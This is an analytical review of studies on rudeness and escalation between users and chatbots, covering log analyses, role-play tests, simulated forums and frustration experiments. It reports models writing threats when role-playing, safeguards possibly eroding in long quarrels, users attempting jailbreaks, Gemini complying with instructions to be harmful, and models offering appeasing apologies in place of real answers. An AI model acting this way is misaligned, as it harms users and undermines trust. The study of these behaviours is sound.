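Hostility here means a match in any of the eight categories, and the list of aggressive demands includes "stop apologizing" and "do not say sorry". People only write those after an apology, so the list would produce some association between apologies and hostility by itself. When Zeng and colleagues dropped the three least accurate categories, including demands, the odds ratio for apologies rose from 1.56 to 1.69, which rules this out as the main explanation.

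But most of what remains is jailbreaks and sexual pressure. A user who asks for an erotic story, gets an apology and asks again more forcefully counts as hostile. Leaving out replies that contained a refusal (1.62) or conversations with a jailbreak (1.52) hardly changed the result, but neither step removes sexual requests that the model dodged without openly refusing. The regression shows that users push harder after an apology or a refusal, but it is much less clear that they become more insulting.

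These findings don't show that apologies cause hostility, because a difficult or forbidden request makes both an apology and an irritated user more likely. The collection has no user identifiers, so nobody can compare the same person's reactions to different replies, and nobody varied the replies at random. Zeng and colleagues suspect that models learned to offer a brief apology as appeasement when they should have fixed the problem. In their sample, 56.6% of genuine apologies came with a refusal or no real answer. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that the missing answer annoys people, so a model that stopped apologising and still failed to answer would do no better. An experiment could settle whether apologies cause hostility by randomly giving users an apology, a corrected answer, both or neither after the same failed request.

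### Why apologetic models receive less hostility

Zeng and colleagues ran the regression separately for 23 models, and for 20 of them hostility was more likely after an apology. But when they compared models with each other, those that apologised more received less hostility after their replies ($r = -0.47$ across 24 models).

Hostile messages can be more common after apologies within each model, even if the model that apologises more gets fewer of them overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that model A apologises in 20% of its replies and gets hostile messages after 1% of its apologies and 0.5% of its other replies. Model B apologises in 5% of its replies and gets hostile messages after 4% of its apologies and 2% of its other replies. For both models, hostile messages are twice as common after an apology. But overall, model A gets them after 0.6% of its replies and model B after 2.1%.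 Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that apologies soothe people.

The totals mostly reflect who uses which model. The share of conversations in which the classifier flagged a user message as harassment ranged from 0.54% for the first Claude to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. The range was 0.20% to 7.03% for first messages, but only 0.34% to 2.26% for messages sent after a reply. Users who wanted to provoke a model, or wanted one without restrictions, apparently chose their model accordingly. Repeated opening prompts exaggerate the contrast, but without them the highest first-message rate was still about fifteen times the lowest, compared with less than seven times for messages after a reply.

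This selection explains most of the differences in how much hostility models receive. It explains the reversed sign less convincingly, though Zeng and colleagues use it for that too. A model's apology rate had almost no relation to the hostility of its users' first messages ($r = 0.05$), so apologetic models don't seem to have attracted gentler people. More likely, the better-trained models of 2023 apologised more and also gave fewer infuriating answers.

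### What newer logs show

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed a far more recent sample, 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from 25 April to 9 May 2026. A language model rated the user's tone in each conversation. It rated 0.9% as rude, which covers dismissive, condescending and hostile language towards the AI, and 81.5% as blunt, meaning terse commands without softening.

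The match with the 0.90% from 2023 is a coincidence, since one figure counts conversations and the other counts messages, under different definitions. The newer figure may also be too low, because Anthropic first removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, under 5% of the total, and these may have included some of the worst abuse. The researchers tuned each rating prompt until it matched human labels on ten sample conversations, which is a weak check for something that occurs once in a hundred.

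In the same study, almost half of the conversations (49.7%) contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Even if every rude conversation was among them, about 98% of the conversations with friction contained no rudeness. Users have even more occasion to complain about coding agents, which write and run code largely by themselves. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. That study didn't rate tone, so it shows how often users had a reason to be annoyed, but not how often they were annoyed.

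The Claude.ai data came grouped into clusters, so they can't show whether anyone grew ruder during a chat. One cluster does resemble the pattern from 2023. In it, users tried to get past a refusal with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority.

Users' politeness to chatbots has declined over the years and, apparently, also declines within sessions. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) found politeness markers in 16.2% of the instructions people gave chatbots in 2023 and in 10.9% in 2025. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) summarises an experiment with 1,684 people in which users' politeness fell faster over a session with an AI than it did between humans. This decline is not yet escalation, since someone who stops typing "please" to a program may only have decided that it makes no difference.

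Emotional conversations show the opposite trend, at least in Anthropic's own figures. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) compared users' first three messages with their last three and found that coaching, counselling and similar chats ended slightly more positively than they began. Anthropic notes that people may simply describe their problem first and then discuss it in more neutral terms. All emotional conversations together made up only 2.9% of use.

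### Whether the two sides grow more alike

Reciprocity predicts that speakers will come to match each other's tone. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, measured something close to this in 15,881 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection that runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 Mini. For comparison they used 10,784 conversations between pairs of people who had been given reading material to chat about. They scored how closely each message matched the one before it:

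$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{4}(\text{lex}_t + \text{syn}_t + \text{prag}_t + \text{emo}_t).$$

The four parts are overlap in vocabulary and similarity in function words (such as "the" and "of"), politeness markers, and sentiment. Each runs from 0 to 1. Linguists call this kind of matching accommodation.

In both collections, accommodation fell steeply in the first tenth or fifth of the conversation. It then levelled off between humans but kept falling in the ChatGPT conversations. The trend was weak, as the assistant's accommodation declined in 56% of conversations and rose in 44%. The second human speaker's vocabulary diverged from the first's faster than the assistant's diverged from the user's. The assistant's clearest decline was in matching the user's sentiment.

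Two people who trade insults match each other closely in sentiment and probably in vocabulary, so a real quarrel could raise this score. The result is therefore not good evidence of growing conflict. When a user gets angry, an assistant should ideally stop matching the user's mood. Also, the human conversations were friendly small talk, so they are a poor stand-in for comment threads.

Softening, a group of markers that includes hedges, apologies, thanks and "please", gave a more surprising result. Between people, replies tended to match a message more closely when it contained more softening (a coefficient of 0.303), but when the message came from ChatGPT, more softening tended to precede a less closely matched reply (−0.470). The effect is small, since even one extra softener in every ten words would lower the accommodation score by little more than 0.01. Its direction is consistent with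 the finding about apologies, which came from a different collection and a different measure, but the same doubt applies to both. ChatGPT may soften most when it is declining something or has made a mistake, and the user may change approach because of the refusal or mistake rather than the softening.

### The thread cues, one by one

These studies don't compare chats that began civilly and turned hostile with similar chats that stayed civil. The Wikipedia results were useful because they came from this kind of comparison. Without it, most of the thread cues have only indirect evidence, or none.

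| Cue in threads | Usually precedes | In chats | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question in the opening | Attack | Untested | Mitiaeva and Xiao count questions only within a wider group |
| Opening sentence starts with "you" | Attack | Untested | Zeng and colleagues count "you" only inside set phrases |
| More "you" in the first reply | Attack | Untested | None |
| Opening disputes or asserts a fact | Attack | Untested, and doubtful | Shao and colleagues: 76.8% of corrections of the AI's factual errors ended productively |
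| Greeting | Civility | Untested | None |
| Thanks or hedges | Civility | Reverses for the assistant, on accommodation only | Mitiaeva and Xiao: −0.470, against 0.303 between humans |
| Offer or request to work together | Civility | May hold | Mitiaeva and Xiao: giving the other side a say goes with more accommodation in both settings |
| First reply starts with "I" or "we" | Civility | Probably reverses when "I" opens an apology or refusal | Zeng and colleagues: odds ratios of 1.25 and 1.72 |
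| Earlier hostile messages | More hostility | Holds for the user's own messages | Zeng and colleagues: odds ratio of about 27 |
| Bad mood from elsewhere | More hostility | Untested | Zeng and colleagues: hostile first messages, many of them jailbreaks |
| Fault-finding at a tense moment | Continued tension | Untested | Baumann and colleagues: frequent complaints, tone not rated |
| Softening or clarifying at a tense moment | Easing | Mixed | Shao and colleagues: 67.1% of users' attempts to clarify ended productively; Zeng and colleagues: more hostility after apologies |

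An earlier hostile message is the cue that holds up best in the chat data, and it is also the least surprising. Cheng and colleagues' participants were reacting to strangers, but in the chats the earlier message came from the same user, so the result shows only that hostile users tend to stay hostile. Testing whether hostility spreads between user and assistant would require measuring how hostile the assistant's replies are, which the apology and refusal markers don't do.

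An assistant's reply that starts with "I" may offer a tentative opinion, as "I would assume" does on Wikipedia, or it may be a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". A program that counted pronouns would score both as equally strong signs of civility.

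## Testing a model that plays a person in a quarrel

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper, linguists at Lancaster University, had a model speak for the people in five real quarrels and scored its replies for rudeness turn by turn. The studies of chat logs did not score the assistants' own replies for rudeness.

### Five disputes over parking

The quarrels come from YouTube clips that their uploaders had labelled "rude" or "nasty". In each clip, strangers argue about parking while somebody films. At every step, Tantucci and Culpeper gave ChatGPT 4.0 everything the real people had said so far and asked for the next speaker's most plausible reply. They then asked it to explain its choice and went on to the next real turn.

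This is a replayed test, so nothing ChatGPT wrote could change the quarrel. Readers can easily forget this because the manuscript prints an insult ChatGPT wrote for a driver ("you speccy little gobshite") directly above a threat it wrote for the man filming him ("I swear I'll key your fucking car"). Under the procedure, ChatGPT wrote the threat in reply to whatever the real driver had said at that point, not to the insult.

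ChatGPT's predictions could err in either direction, and in this dispute they made the angriest speaker too mild and the politest too rude. When the driver asked the other man what it had to do with him, the man swore at him at length about people taking up the spaces for families. ChatGPT's line for the man was "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate". The driver then threatened to smash the man's glasses into his face. The man swore at him again, but ChatGPT's line was "real tough guy, aren't you?" Later the driver's passenger said "Excuse me" and asked the man to please move, but ChatGPT's line for her was "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone".

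### Scoring an insult

To compare people with ChatGPT, Tantucci and Culpeper gave every turn a score:

$$\text{score} = 2C + W + P + L.$$

$C$ is the number of set rude formulas in the turn, such as "you" followed by an insult or a threat of the form "do that again and I'll...". $W$ is the number of rude or negative words. $P$ is 1 if the speaker aims the remark at the other person with "you". $L$ is the length of the turn in words, rescaled so that a turn of average length gets 0.

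"You fucking idiot" contains one formula (2 points), two rude words (2 points) and "you" (1 point), so it scores 5 before the adjustment for length. Without "you" it would score 4, and "idiot" alone would score 3.

The adjustment for length can outweigh an insult. In the paper's worked examples, a bare "No" ends up at −1.3, and a 24-word turn gets 2.6 points for length alone. On that scale, "Idiot!" would score about 1.7, below a polite turn of 24 words. The researchers include length as a sign of how much effort a speaker puts into being rude. This makes sense for comparing one rant with another, but it is awkward for judging whether a fairly mild speaker is becoming ruder.

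The score excludes sarcasm, which the researchers recorded separately as "implicational impoliteness", meaning rudeness that the listener has to infer from context, as in "thank you … for ruining my day". They coded ChatGPT's turns by hand, and agreement between coders on a fifth of the data was good (0.87 for the counts, where 1 is perfect).

### What the scores show

| | People | ChatGPT | Difference, with 95% interval |
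|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of a turn | 1.57 | 1.04 | 0.53 (0.08 to 0.97) |
| Rude words per turn | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Turns with indirect rudeness | 9% | 27% | −1.25 in log-odds (−1.79 to −0.74) |
| Average gap between a turn and the one it answers | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 (−0.44 to 0.65) |

People were ruder overall, mostly because they swore more. ChatGPT was about three times as likely as people to use sarcasm or another indirect form of rudeness. The score leaves out these indirect forms, so it probably understates how rude ChatGPT's lines were. An earlier small study by Culpeper suggested that people find unconventional rudeness more offensive, other things being equal.

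ChatGPT's score also rose by 0.08 a turn, which Tantucci and Culpeper describe as about one point every 15 turns. The main text of the accepted manuscript gives the interval for this rise as 0.1 to 0.14, which can't be right because it excludes 0.08. The appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14, so the main text is almost certainly missing a zero. The main text's interval for the gap between people and ChatGPT (0.04 to 0.73) also looks like a mistake, since the appendix gives those numbers for a different quantity. The table above uses the appendix's figures.

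The corrected interval excludes zero, but only just. At its lower end, ChatGPT would need 100 turns to become one point ruder.

### Why the rise is weak evidence of escalation

Culpeper, Tantucci and Field had already found that rudeness tends to rise from turn to turn in human disputes of this kind, so a model that predicted every turn equally well would produce ruder lines towards the end. Tantucci and Culpeper think instead that the accumulating quarrel progressively overrides ChatGPT's safeguards. Their regression for the rise includes the turn number but not the rudeness of the human turn that ChatGPT was answering, so it can't separate the two explanations. One way to separate them would be to show ChatGPT the same late turn twice, once with the whole quarrel before it and once with only the last few lines.

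ChatGPT's explanations of its replies fit the simpler reading. One begins "From an interactional pragmatics perspective, C has two main options" and then compares escalating with justifying himself, which is commentary on a character, written for a linguist. The explanations are only weak support, because a model's account of its own reply may not describe how it produced the reply. ChatGPT also sometimes asked for confirmation that the rude material was for an academic project and not meant to cause harm. If the researchers confirmed this in the same chat, ChatGPT had permission for its later replies that it lacked for the earlier ones.

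Length might also explain some of the rise. In the worked examples, each extra word adds about 0.17 points, so replies that grew by one word every two turns would produce a rise of about 0.08 a turn with no extra insults. The printed threats are rude, and the researchers say that insults and rude words increased along with length, but they don't give a separate rate for each.

The finding that ChatGPT matched the rudeness of the turn before it is harder to accept. It seems to rest on the average gap in rudeness between a turn and the one it answers, which was close to zero. But rudeness scores of 2, 8, 1, 7 and 2 have gaps of +6, −7, +6 and −5, which average zero even though every turn is far from the one before it. Any sequence that ends near where it began will pass this test. A more direct test would be whether ruder turns get ruder replies.

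The same applies to the finding that, in both the human and the ChatGPT data, a less rude turn tended to follow an indirect insult. Sarcasm may well have calmed some of the real arguments, but ChatGPT's sarcasm can't have calmed anyone, because the people in the car park never heard what ChatGPT wrote.

The study also covers only five disputes, which the uploaders picked for being nasty. The regression has no term for which dispute a turn came from, so one especially heated quarrel could account for much of the rise, and the interval probably understates the uncertainty. The study is therefore much more useful for finding examples than for estimating rates.

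### Whether imitation and restraint must conflict

Tantucci and Culpeper argue more generally that chat models face an "AI moral dilemma". Developers train a model both to imitate human conversation and to avoid being rude, so the better it reproduces human reciprocity, the more it will breach its own safeguards. They consider this conflict inherent in such systems and "hardly solvable". In Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, Tantucci says that AI can escalate when humans do, "effectively overruling the very moral safeguards designed to prevent this", and extends the concern to robotics, governance and diplomacy.

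The argument depends on the premise that a chat model's overriding aim is to be like humans. That describes pretraining fairly well, but post-training aims at a particular character. A model that imitates a patient receptionist or an experienced mediator is imitating a human as faithfully as one that imitates a furious motorist. Here the researchers prompted the model to play the motorist, so much of the conflict came from their request.

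Even then, ChatGPT swore less than the people did and often used sarcasm instead. The two kinds of training seem to have produced a compromise, so "overruling" is too strong a word. The announcement's headline, about AI giving as good as it gets or better, is also hard to reconcile with ChatGPT scoring half a point lower than the people.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Safeguards that work on the first message might work less well after pages of abuse, even if nobody has asked the model to play a role. This is a reasonable concern, but these five replays don't test it.

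OpenAI responded that the study had used GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since made its models more reliable in long conversations, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*. This is a good reason not to apply the study's numbers to current products, but it doesn't settle whether a newer model would write the same threat for the same motorist. I expect any model that is good at dialogue could.

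### A simulated forum that starts quarrels but does not build them

Hostile messages can provoke more hostility in a simulated forum, where models write all the messages and answer each other. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) simulated a technology forum on Voat, a defunct site that resembled Reddit. It compared 30 runs of the simulation, each covering 30 simulated days, with 30 periods of the same length from the real forum.

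Each simulated user, or agent, had a short profile with an age, an education level, interests and one of four right-of-centre political leanings. The profile also set how toxic the agent should be: "absolutely no" for 80% of agents, "no" for 15% and "moderately" for 5%. The researchers used an uncensored model, Dolphin Mistral 24B, because ordinary chat models tend to be polite and agree. A classifier then scored the toxicity of every message from 0 to 1.

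| Mean toxicity | Simulation | Real Voat |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |

The simulated forum was more toxic overall than the real one, but only because the agents wrote opening posts that were nearly four times as toxic as real ones. Their comments were milder than real comments.

In the simulation, toxicity also rose with depth, the number of replies between a message and the opening post (rank correlation 0.122). This might be escalation, or it might only reflect that comments are more toxic than opening posts. A shuffle test can distinguish between these explanations.

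Suppose an opening post has a toxicity score of 0.05 and the comments at depths 1, 2 and 3 score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The rank correlation between depth and toxicity is 0.8. If we keep the opening post first and put the three comment scores in every possible order, the correlations are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. They average 0.6 because the mild post always comes first. Half of the orders give a correlation at least as high as the real one, so the 0.8 is no evidence that the comments themselves get worse.

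A whole forum has too many messages to try every order, so a program shuffles them at random many times. In the simulated forum, 95% of the shuffles gave a correlation between 0.121 and 0.127. The correlation before shuffling was 0.122, which falls inside that range ($p = 0.896$). Tomašević and colleagues conclude that the difference between posts and comments explains the whole pattern, with no sign of escalation within threads.

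The agents had little opportunity to escalate, though. They had no memory, they saw at most three earlier messages when they opened a thread, and the average thread contained only 2.5 messages, including the opening post. An assistant in a long chat has far more of the quarrel in its context, so the lack of escalation in this forum is weak evidence about long chats.

### Whether real threads get worse with depth

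The simulated forum would differ from real ones in this respect only if real threads get more toxic as they go deeper. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that whether they do depends on who labels the comments. In a set of 1.25 million comments from news sites, the share that crowdworkers had rated toxic fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. When Claude Haiku labelled the same comments, the share rose by 0.93 points per level.

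Most of the false rise came from the word "you". Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments the crowdworkers considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Deeper replies address someone more often, so Haiku wrongly flagged them more often. In a 5% sample, rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise.

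The crowdworkers saw each comment without the one it answered, so they may have missed hostility that only makes sense in context. Even so, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be rated toxic as replies to other comments. People can therefore answer rudeness with rudeness while threads, on average, get no more toxic with depth. This could happen, for example, if hostile exchanges die out about as fast as new ones begin. Similarly, a model that answered a rude message with equal rudeness would not necessarily escalate the quarrel.

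This is also a reason for caution when using a language model to score role-played quarrels, where speakers often say "you". Yue and Vance did not find the same bias in chatbot dialogues, but a role-played argument may resemble a comment thread more than an ordinary chat does. Tantucci and Culpeper avoided the problem by coding by hand. They scored a separate point for "you", but only where it tied a negative remark to the person addressed.

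### How much the instructions matter

The amount of hostility in a simulation depends heavily on the profiles and instructions researchers give the model. When Tomašević and colleagues replaced the agents' profiles with neutral ones in a separate set of ten-day runs, mean toxicity fell by 47%. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) tried three prompts on an uncensored model and measured how far the resulting toxicity scores were from those of real Reddit users, where 0 would be a perfect match. A prompt that didn't mention toxic language gave 1.37, one that explicitly allowed it gave 0.57, and one that asked the model to fit it to the information supplied gave 0.07. They sensibly chose the last, but a simulation tuned to match Reddit's toxicity can't be evidence that models are naturally that toxic.

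Models also err in both directions when they imitate people. ChatGPT's motorists were milder than the real ones, but *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested were more toxic than the users they imitated. The researchers gave each model a user's past tweets and compared the toxicity of its replies with that of the tweets. Most replies were more toxic than the user's median tweet, and Gemini's clustered near the user's most toxic ones.

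Simulations are more useful for testing whether one message causes the next to be hostile. Fidone and colleagues ran each simulation twice, changing only whether toxic agents received a message from a moderator. In one thread, an agent softened its reply after receiving such a message. A second agent, which had never seen the message, then wrote a less toxic answer than its counterpart in the run without moderation. The researchers report that toxicity spread between agents. This is the kind of evidence required to show that participants drive each other's hostility, although it comes from an uncensored model playing characters.

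### From playing a character to speaking as the assistant

Five disputes are enough to show that ChatGPT could write a threat for an angry character, but in none of them is a user rude to the assistant. Tantucci and Culpeper cite one experiment that comes closer to testing that, in which Quan and Chen sent ChatGPT 4.0 artificially rude prompts. Its replies were less engaged than its replies to polite prompts, but not clearly rude.

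The parking transcripts could help to connect the two questions. An experimenter could give a current model the same angry turns with two different instructions, one asking for the other motorist's next line and one presenting the turns as messages from a user to the assistant. If the model produced insults only when writing the motorist's lines, its portrayal of an angry character would not be carrying over into its replies as an assistant. If it also insulted the user, and did so more often after a long quarrel than after a short one, that would directly support the worry that safeguards wear down.

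The experiment would have to be live to show whether hostility then spreads. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) has a suitable design. Researchers run the same simulated Reddit thread twice with the same random seed, making one agent toxic in the first run and neutral in the second. If one of the other speakers were an assistant in its default role, any difference in its replies would come from the manipulated agent's instructions.

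## Testing the assistant when it speaks as itself

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within days users were complaining that it went off topic or answered rudely. According to GeekWire, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that one conversation had unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its "designed tone".

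Microsoft suggested two causes. A very long session might confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes tried to "respond or reflect in the tone" in which people addressed it, which resembles the reciprocity that Culpeper and colleagues found between people. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never run into it.

Microsoft soon limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, where an exchange is one question and its reply. About 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages, which is well past 15 questions. The session limit rose to 6 the following week (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*) and to 30 by 1 June (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Between those two increases, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) still listed the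 limit as the remedy for what it called "conversational drift".

The episode is weak evidence about causes. A short session keeps a model from getting confused and from picking up a hostile tone, so the cap could have worked under either explanation. Microsoft also introduced a choice of three chat tones while the limit was six exchanges. By June the limit was thirty, twice the length at which the trouble had begun, so the company had either found another way to keep the tone steady or decided to tolerate the remaining cases. Its posts about the problem and the cap include no count of hostile replies that would help determine which.

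### Chatbots in conversation with rude people

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in live conversations with people who had recently posted rude comments. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities. If the moderators or their software had removed a comment, and Perspective also rated it as probably toxic, the researchers invited its writer to chat with a bot. Participation was voluntary and unpaid. Of the 893 people who agreed, some went into a control group that had no contact with a bot, and the bots held 553 conversations with the others.

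The bots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. Their input included the removed comment and the whole conversation, and they were meant to get people to think about their online behavior. This is closer to an assistant's normal role than playing a furious motorist.

People trolled or were hostile in 21% of the conversations, for example by swearing at the bot, dismissing it or trying to jailbreak it. The researchers call the bots "unflappable" and write that the bots never responded in anger or frustration, but elsewhere they say only that the bots "typically" stayed calm.

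That judgment rests mainly on a close reading of 150 conversations, about 25 of which would have been hostile if the sample was typical. If a bot had an outburst in a share $p$ of hostile chats, the chance of seeing none in 25 would be $(1-p)^{25}$, which is still about 5% when $p$ is 11%. The reading therefore rules out frequent outbursts but not occasional ones. The researchers then labeled the remaining conversations and noticed no new themes, which makes regular outbursts even less likely.

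Halfway through, they changed their approach because participants were defensive and found the bots condescending.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | Why did you write the removed comment? | What makes online conversations productive, or what have you done online that you aren't proud of? |
| People who accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
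| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The drop in hostility is large ($p < 0.001$), but the bots' manner may not explain all of it. The first invitation mentioned the removed comment, and twice the share of people accepted it, perhaps because it attracted those who wanted to argue about the removal. Later participants also talked to a newer model. Foote and colleagues assigned people to conditions within each wave, so comparing the waves isn't a proper experiment.

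Participants did not always calm down when the bot stayed calm. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" An assistant can evidently provoke a user without being hostile, and a test that only checks its replies for insults would miss this.

The study provides little evidence about whether users escalate. The median conversation had only three messages from each side, and the labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show whether a user was hostile from the start or became hostile later.

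### Sarcasm that fades

If long conversations made assistants ruder, an assistant that began rude should stay rude or get worse. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this with three models. They had a language model write 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. They replayed every script to each model three times: once with no added instruction, once with an instruction to be cynical and sarcastic while still giving some help, and once with an instruction to be cold and impersonal. A judge model, calibrated on human ratings, scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

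For each sarcastic reply, the researchers measured how far it was from the same model's default reply to the same message:

$$D = |Y_{\text{sarcastic}} - Y_{\text{default}}|.$$

They averaged this distance over the scores for harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. For the cold replies, they used the scores for empathy and human-like presentation instead.

| Model | Sarcastic: distance from default, early to late | Sarcastic: change in inappropriate communication over 100 turns | Cold: distance from default, early to late |
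|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 to 1.16 | −2.91 | 2.71 to 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 to 1.12 | −3.00 | 2.61 to 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 to 3.65 | −0.15 | 2.97 to 2.51 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini moved more than halfway back to the default, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed almost as sarcastic as it was at the start. In all 100 trials of a separate test, Gemini complied with an instruction to be unethical and psychologically harmful. GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode that instruction every time, and every DeepSeek trial ended in a block or an error.

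Two of the three models, then, de-escalated. But the simulated users did nothing to keep the hostility going. The researchers had screened the scripts for harmful content, and because the scripts were fixed, the users could not react to a nasty reply. The models may have been returning to their default tone, or they may have been copying the user's, as Microsoft thought Bing did. Hostile scripts would separate these explanations, because only a model returning to its default would still soften.

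The cold replies also became warmer in all three models, so the models seem to drift towards their default manner, not only away from rudeness. Lu and colleagues saw the reverse in a conversation with a distressed user, where Llama drifted away from its default, so the length of a conversation evidently doesn't determine the direction by itself. Reani and colleagues also used a sliding window, which keeps only the more recent part of a long conversation in the model's input, so the input at turn 100 did not necessarily include a hundred turns of sarcasm.

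### Collapse instead of attack

An assistant can also lose its composure without attacking anyone. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* includes in its definition calling oneself useless, apologising repeatedly, giving up in despair, writing lines such as "[deep breath]", and breaking down into gibberish. The paper provides 80 test messages, including rants in capitals, personal insults and complaints about a fourth wrong answer. Before any extra training, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, averaged below 0.06 on a scale from 0 (composed) to 1 (a clear loss of composure). Each test is a single message, so it can't show whether distress builds up over a conversation.

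In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested whether models' frustration builds up over a conversation. They gave nine models questions, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and then told each model several times that it was wrong. A judge model rated each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as strong negative emotion.

Over 70% of the eight-reply conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reached a score of 5. The model's mean score rose from 1.5 on the first reply to 5.5 on the eighth, and in its worst replies it wrote in capitals, half-sentences and crying emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". Outside the Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% of conversations reached 5.

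The users in the longest conversations disagreed without being rude, writing things like "No, that's not right" and "Still incorrect". To find out what caused the rise, the researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| Set-up, with impossible puzzles | Mean frustration | Replies scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| User rejects each answer | 1.5 rising to 5.5 | About 80% by the fifth turn |
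| User writes "Continue" or "Okay" instead | Flat at about 1.7 | Almost none |
| User rejects each answer, but software hides the model's earlier replies | 1.7 rising to 3.4 | About 14% by the fifth turn |
| Whole history pasted into one user message | Reaches 5.7 | 77% by the eighth turn |

Failing at a puzzle for eight turns did not cause distress without the rejections. The rejections alone caused some, and much of the rest came from the model's own earlier replies. The studies of comment threads have no close counterpart to this largely self-driven escalation in expressed distress. The mechanism is still somewhat uncertain, because hiding the earlier replies removes the failed sums along with the despair. A better control would remove only the emotional words and keep the sums.

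Very little of this was aimed at the user. Soligo and colleagues also had an auditor model provoke several open models with dismissal and threats, and the Gemma models scored highest for fear, depression and frustration but not for anger. A few replies from other models were sharper. After repeated rejections, Grok 4.1 suggested that the user was attempting a jailbreak and told them to "drop the pretense". Gemini Flash said it would no longer respond to messages containing only "Wrong". The Grok reply might count as a flash of hostility under the definition in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. The Gemini reply is closer to setting a boundary, though it did so ungracefully.

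The judge model seems least reliable on calm replies. It gave a Claude Sonnet 4.5 reply a score of 6, though the printed excerpt is plain arithmetic with the word "FORBIDDEN" in capitals. Errors like this make the calmer models look more distressed than they were, so the real gap between them and Gemma may be larger.

The researchers gave several models the beginning of a deeply despairing reply to continue, and none recovered consistently, not even those that rarely became distressed on their own. A short round of extra training cut Gemma's share of strongly negative replies from 35% to 0.3%, but when the retrained model was given such a beginning, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. It seems easier to prevent distress from starting than to reverse it once it is severe.

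The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 2.5 family, all of which now have successors. For later models, Soligo and colleagues mention only isolated observations from the developers' safety reports. Google described Gemini 3 Pro using a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated, and Anthropic found signs of distress in Claude Opus 4.6 when its reasoning was conflicted. These observations show that the behaviour had not disappeared, but they include no rate to compare with Gemma's.

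### Simulated users who answer back

*Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) used a live test with simulated users to compare a standard prompt with one based on nonviolent communication, a method for defusing conflict. The second prompt told the assistant to acknowledge feelings, avoid blame and ask questions before giving advice.

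Three small models played users with a grievance, such as a manager whose employee had missed a deadline. The researchers call them low, medium and high in resistance because, in trials, the larger models stuck to the original complaint more consistently. Each conversation had five turns, with 500 conversations for every combination. A judge model scored the change in the user's conflict level from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better).

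| Assistant | Low resistance, standard to nonviolent | Medium resistance | High resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 to 1.11 | 0.50 to 0.66 | −0.53 to −0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.05 to 1.23 | 0.20 to 0.39 | −0.69 to −0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.19 to 1.35 | 0.75 to 0.86 | −1.15 to −0.93 |

The nonviolent prompt improved the score in all nine combinations, and scores from a second judge model changed in the same direction. With the most resistant user, the share of conversations that got worse fell from 64% to 56% for Llama, from 70% to 62% for Qwen and from 84% to 76% for Mistral. The assistant's replies therefore affected these users, but only modestly.

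Switching from the least to the most resistant simulated user lowered the scores by 1.5 to 2.3 points, roughly ten times the effect of the prompt. Mistral scored highest of the assistants with the first two users and lowest with the third, so a developer who tested with only one simulated user could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model calms people down.

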